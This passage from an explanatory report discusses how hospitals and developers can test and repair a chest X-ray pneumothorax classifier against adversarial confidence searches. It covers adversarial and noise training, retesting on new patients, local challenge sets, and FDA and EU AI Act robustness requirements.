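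If compression scaling moved the range from 0.50–0.75 to 0.90–0.95, a wrong answer at 0.62 would be rescaled to 0.92 and become a false-confidence event. The method scores well because most of the ECE after this search comes from correct answers that have lost confidence, which it restores. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about any defence against overconfidence. AAA's results are also hard to apply here, because a search with full access to the network can bypass the altered scores.

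Adversarial training searches for altered images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. On CIFAR-100 it lowered the ResNet's accuracy from 88% to 79%. Obadinma and colleagues also trained networks on images from their own confidence searches. This lowered accuracy less, to 84%, but on all three collections it protected calibration less well than ordinary adversarial training. Three networks from a public ranking of the most resistant models were only 62 to 69% accurate on CIFAR-100, with an ECE of 0.137 to 0.190 before any search.

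*Improving Vision Model Robustness against Misclassification and Uncertainty Attacks* (Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer variant, which trains networks on images altered to lower confidence without changing the label. One search for such images makes two classes nearly tie, and another spreads probability over all the classes. The benchmarks cover six network designs and seven datasets, including medical images. On CIFAR-10, the training gave the best resistance to all the searches that lower confidence. It also matched or beat ordinary adversarial training against attacks that change the label, with half as many gradient steps. However, the fault found in the pneumothorax audit was overconfidence. A network trained to stay confident might also stay confident when it is wrong, so a team that tries this method should count false-confidence events before and after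 training.

A 2020 method by Stutz and colleagues is better suited to this fault. It trains a network to give altered images low confidence, so that a threshold can filter them out. Obadinma and colleagues describe the method but did not include it in their comparison.

The noise training of Hein and colleagues does something similar for images that resemble no real case. Half of each training batch consists of noise, made either from random pixels or by shuffling the pixels of training images, and then blurred. The training minimises

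loss on real images + λ × average over noise images of (highest log confidence within the budget)

This training could help with corrupted files or images of the wrong body part. It is unlikely to fix the 48 failures, which lie within two grey levels of real chest films. However, the method lowered confidence on some altered versions of ordinary images.

Ensembles offer partial protection at best. Obadinma and colleagues tested theirs only against searches that lower confidence, so their result doesn't show how well averaging resists searches that raise it. Ensembles may also fail to fix the drain problem, because networks trained on the same films could all learn the same shortcut.

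Referring low-confidence films to a clinician cannot catch these errors, because false-confidence events by definition score above the threshold. Referring every film with a drain, whatever its score, would work better, but it would take radiologists' time and need a reliable way to spot drains. Radiologists may also follow a wrong prediction, so they should read these films before they see the classifier's output.

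Narrowing the classifier's use is the fastest response and needs no retraining. The hospital could restrict it to outpatients without drains, or use it only to move suspicious films up the queue. The FDA notes that poor performance in a subgroup may limit the population for which a device is suitable. However, a restriction does not help with the six undrained pneumothoraces, so until a repair works, a radiologist should read every film that the classifier labels negative.

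### Retesting after a repair

A network trained against one search often learns to resist that search in particular, so the team should also retest with a probe it didn't use in training. Hein and colleagues partly did this by training with 40 search steps and testing with 200. With a step size of 0.0075, 40 steps add up to 0.30, exactly the budget, so the training search could barely reach the edge, while the longer one could keep searching within the budget. But both searches used the same step size, budget and kind of noise, so the test was stronger than the training search but not very different from it.

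A better retest changes the search method as well as the amount of searching. The team could train with PGD on the logit, then test with restarts, a gradient-free search and a search over scanner settings. They could also hide the lungs to see whether the classifier's confidence stays high.

The retest also needs new patients. The 48 failing films can help guide the repair, but after that they are no longer a fair test. In its general guidance on validation, the FDA likewise advises against adjusting a model in light of its test results. The control, the pass mark and the readers' instructions should stay the same, so that a lower count reflects the repair.

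### A challenge set of local films

A hospital can also test the classifier on a small set of its own real films, with extra uncommon and clinically important cases. One Canadian site tried this with 410 chest X-rays, about 1% of its yearly total. Staff defined the intended use, chose which kinds of difficult cases to include, worked out how many films they needed and collected them. They then ran four classifiers on the films, one from an outside developer and three trained on open datasets.

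Sensitivity differed from the developers' own figure by 20.7% (95% interval 13.5% to 29.1%), and specificity by 10.5%. For critical findings, performance dropped by 43.4% (27.4% to 59.8%). An expert who reviewed the errors found a missed pneumomediastinum (air in the middle of the chest), which can signal an emergency. The intervals are wide because there were few films of each kind of difficult case. Because the mix of cases was enriched, none of these figures is the site's everyday error rate.

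Still, the challenge set provides errors on real patients' films, which a gradient probe does not, and it needs no access to the weights. But it can only reveal problems with cases that somebody thought to include, and the Canadian site measured missed findings and false alarms rather than confidence.

The probe and the challenge set work well together. The probe has pointed to drains, so the team should include films with a drain and no pneumothorax in its challenge set and record how many score 0.90 or more. If many do, the fault is real and the team should not use the classifier on such patients. If none of 100 do, the team has less reason for alarm but should still repair the weakness if it can and watch these films closely. If a classifier misses critical findings in the challenge set, the team should not use it at all, even if it passes the probe.

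### Requirements in the United States

The FDA's guidance is still a draft, and even the final version would not be binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

The draft recommends testing robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in the input, with the extent of testing depending on the risk. It also recommends repeating measurements where feasible and reporting results by subgroup, including the make of imaging equipment. For cybersecurity, the minimum is fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed inputs, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. The FDA lists altered inputs that cause misclassification as a threat, and suggests that developers consider adversarial training and describe any loss of accuracy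 it causes. Its recommendations on validation and cybersecurity do not mention gradient-based testing, but a developer can still submit a probe as evidence of robustness, and the agency encourages early discussion of novel validation methods.

Repairs to a product already on the market may require a new application. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes how developers can plan for them. A developer with such a plan can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan for the pneumothorax classifier could cover retraining on more films with drains, along with the retest and its pass mark.

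### Requirements in the European Union

The robustness duties in the EU's AI Act do not yet apply to medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The firm Taylor Wessing says that AI-enabled medical devices remain in the high-risk category.

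Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must also declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and security measures should cover adversarial examples. The article does not mention gradient-based testing or set a pass mark. Its second paragraph requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

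The closest the EU AI Act comes to describing a gradient probe is its mention of adversarial examples, which it describes as inputs designed to make a model err. A search that turns a correct answer into a confident wrong one clearly fits that description, but one that only raises confidence in an unchanged answer may not. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) uses "non-adversarial robustness" mainly for changes in output that follow a distribution shift. On that reading, a search over pixels would mostly support the cybersecurity duty, and a search over realistic scanner settings the robustness duty.

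These duties could still be reduced. A new paragraph in Article 2 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows limits on Articles 9 to 15 where medical device law already gives equal or better protection. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the aim is to reduce duplication without lowering protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules, so a developer preparing for 2028 can't yet know how much of Article 15 will apply to a chest X-ray classifier.
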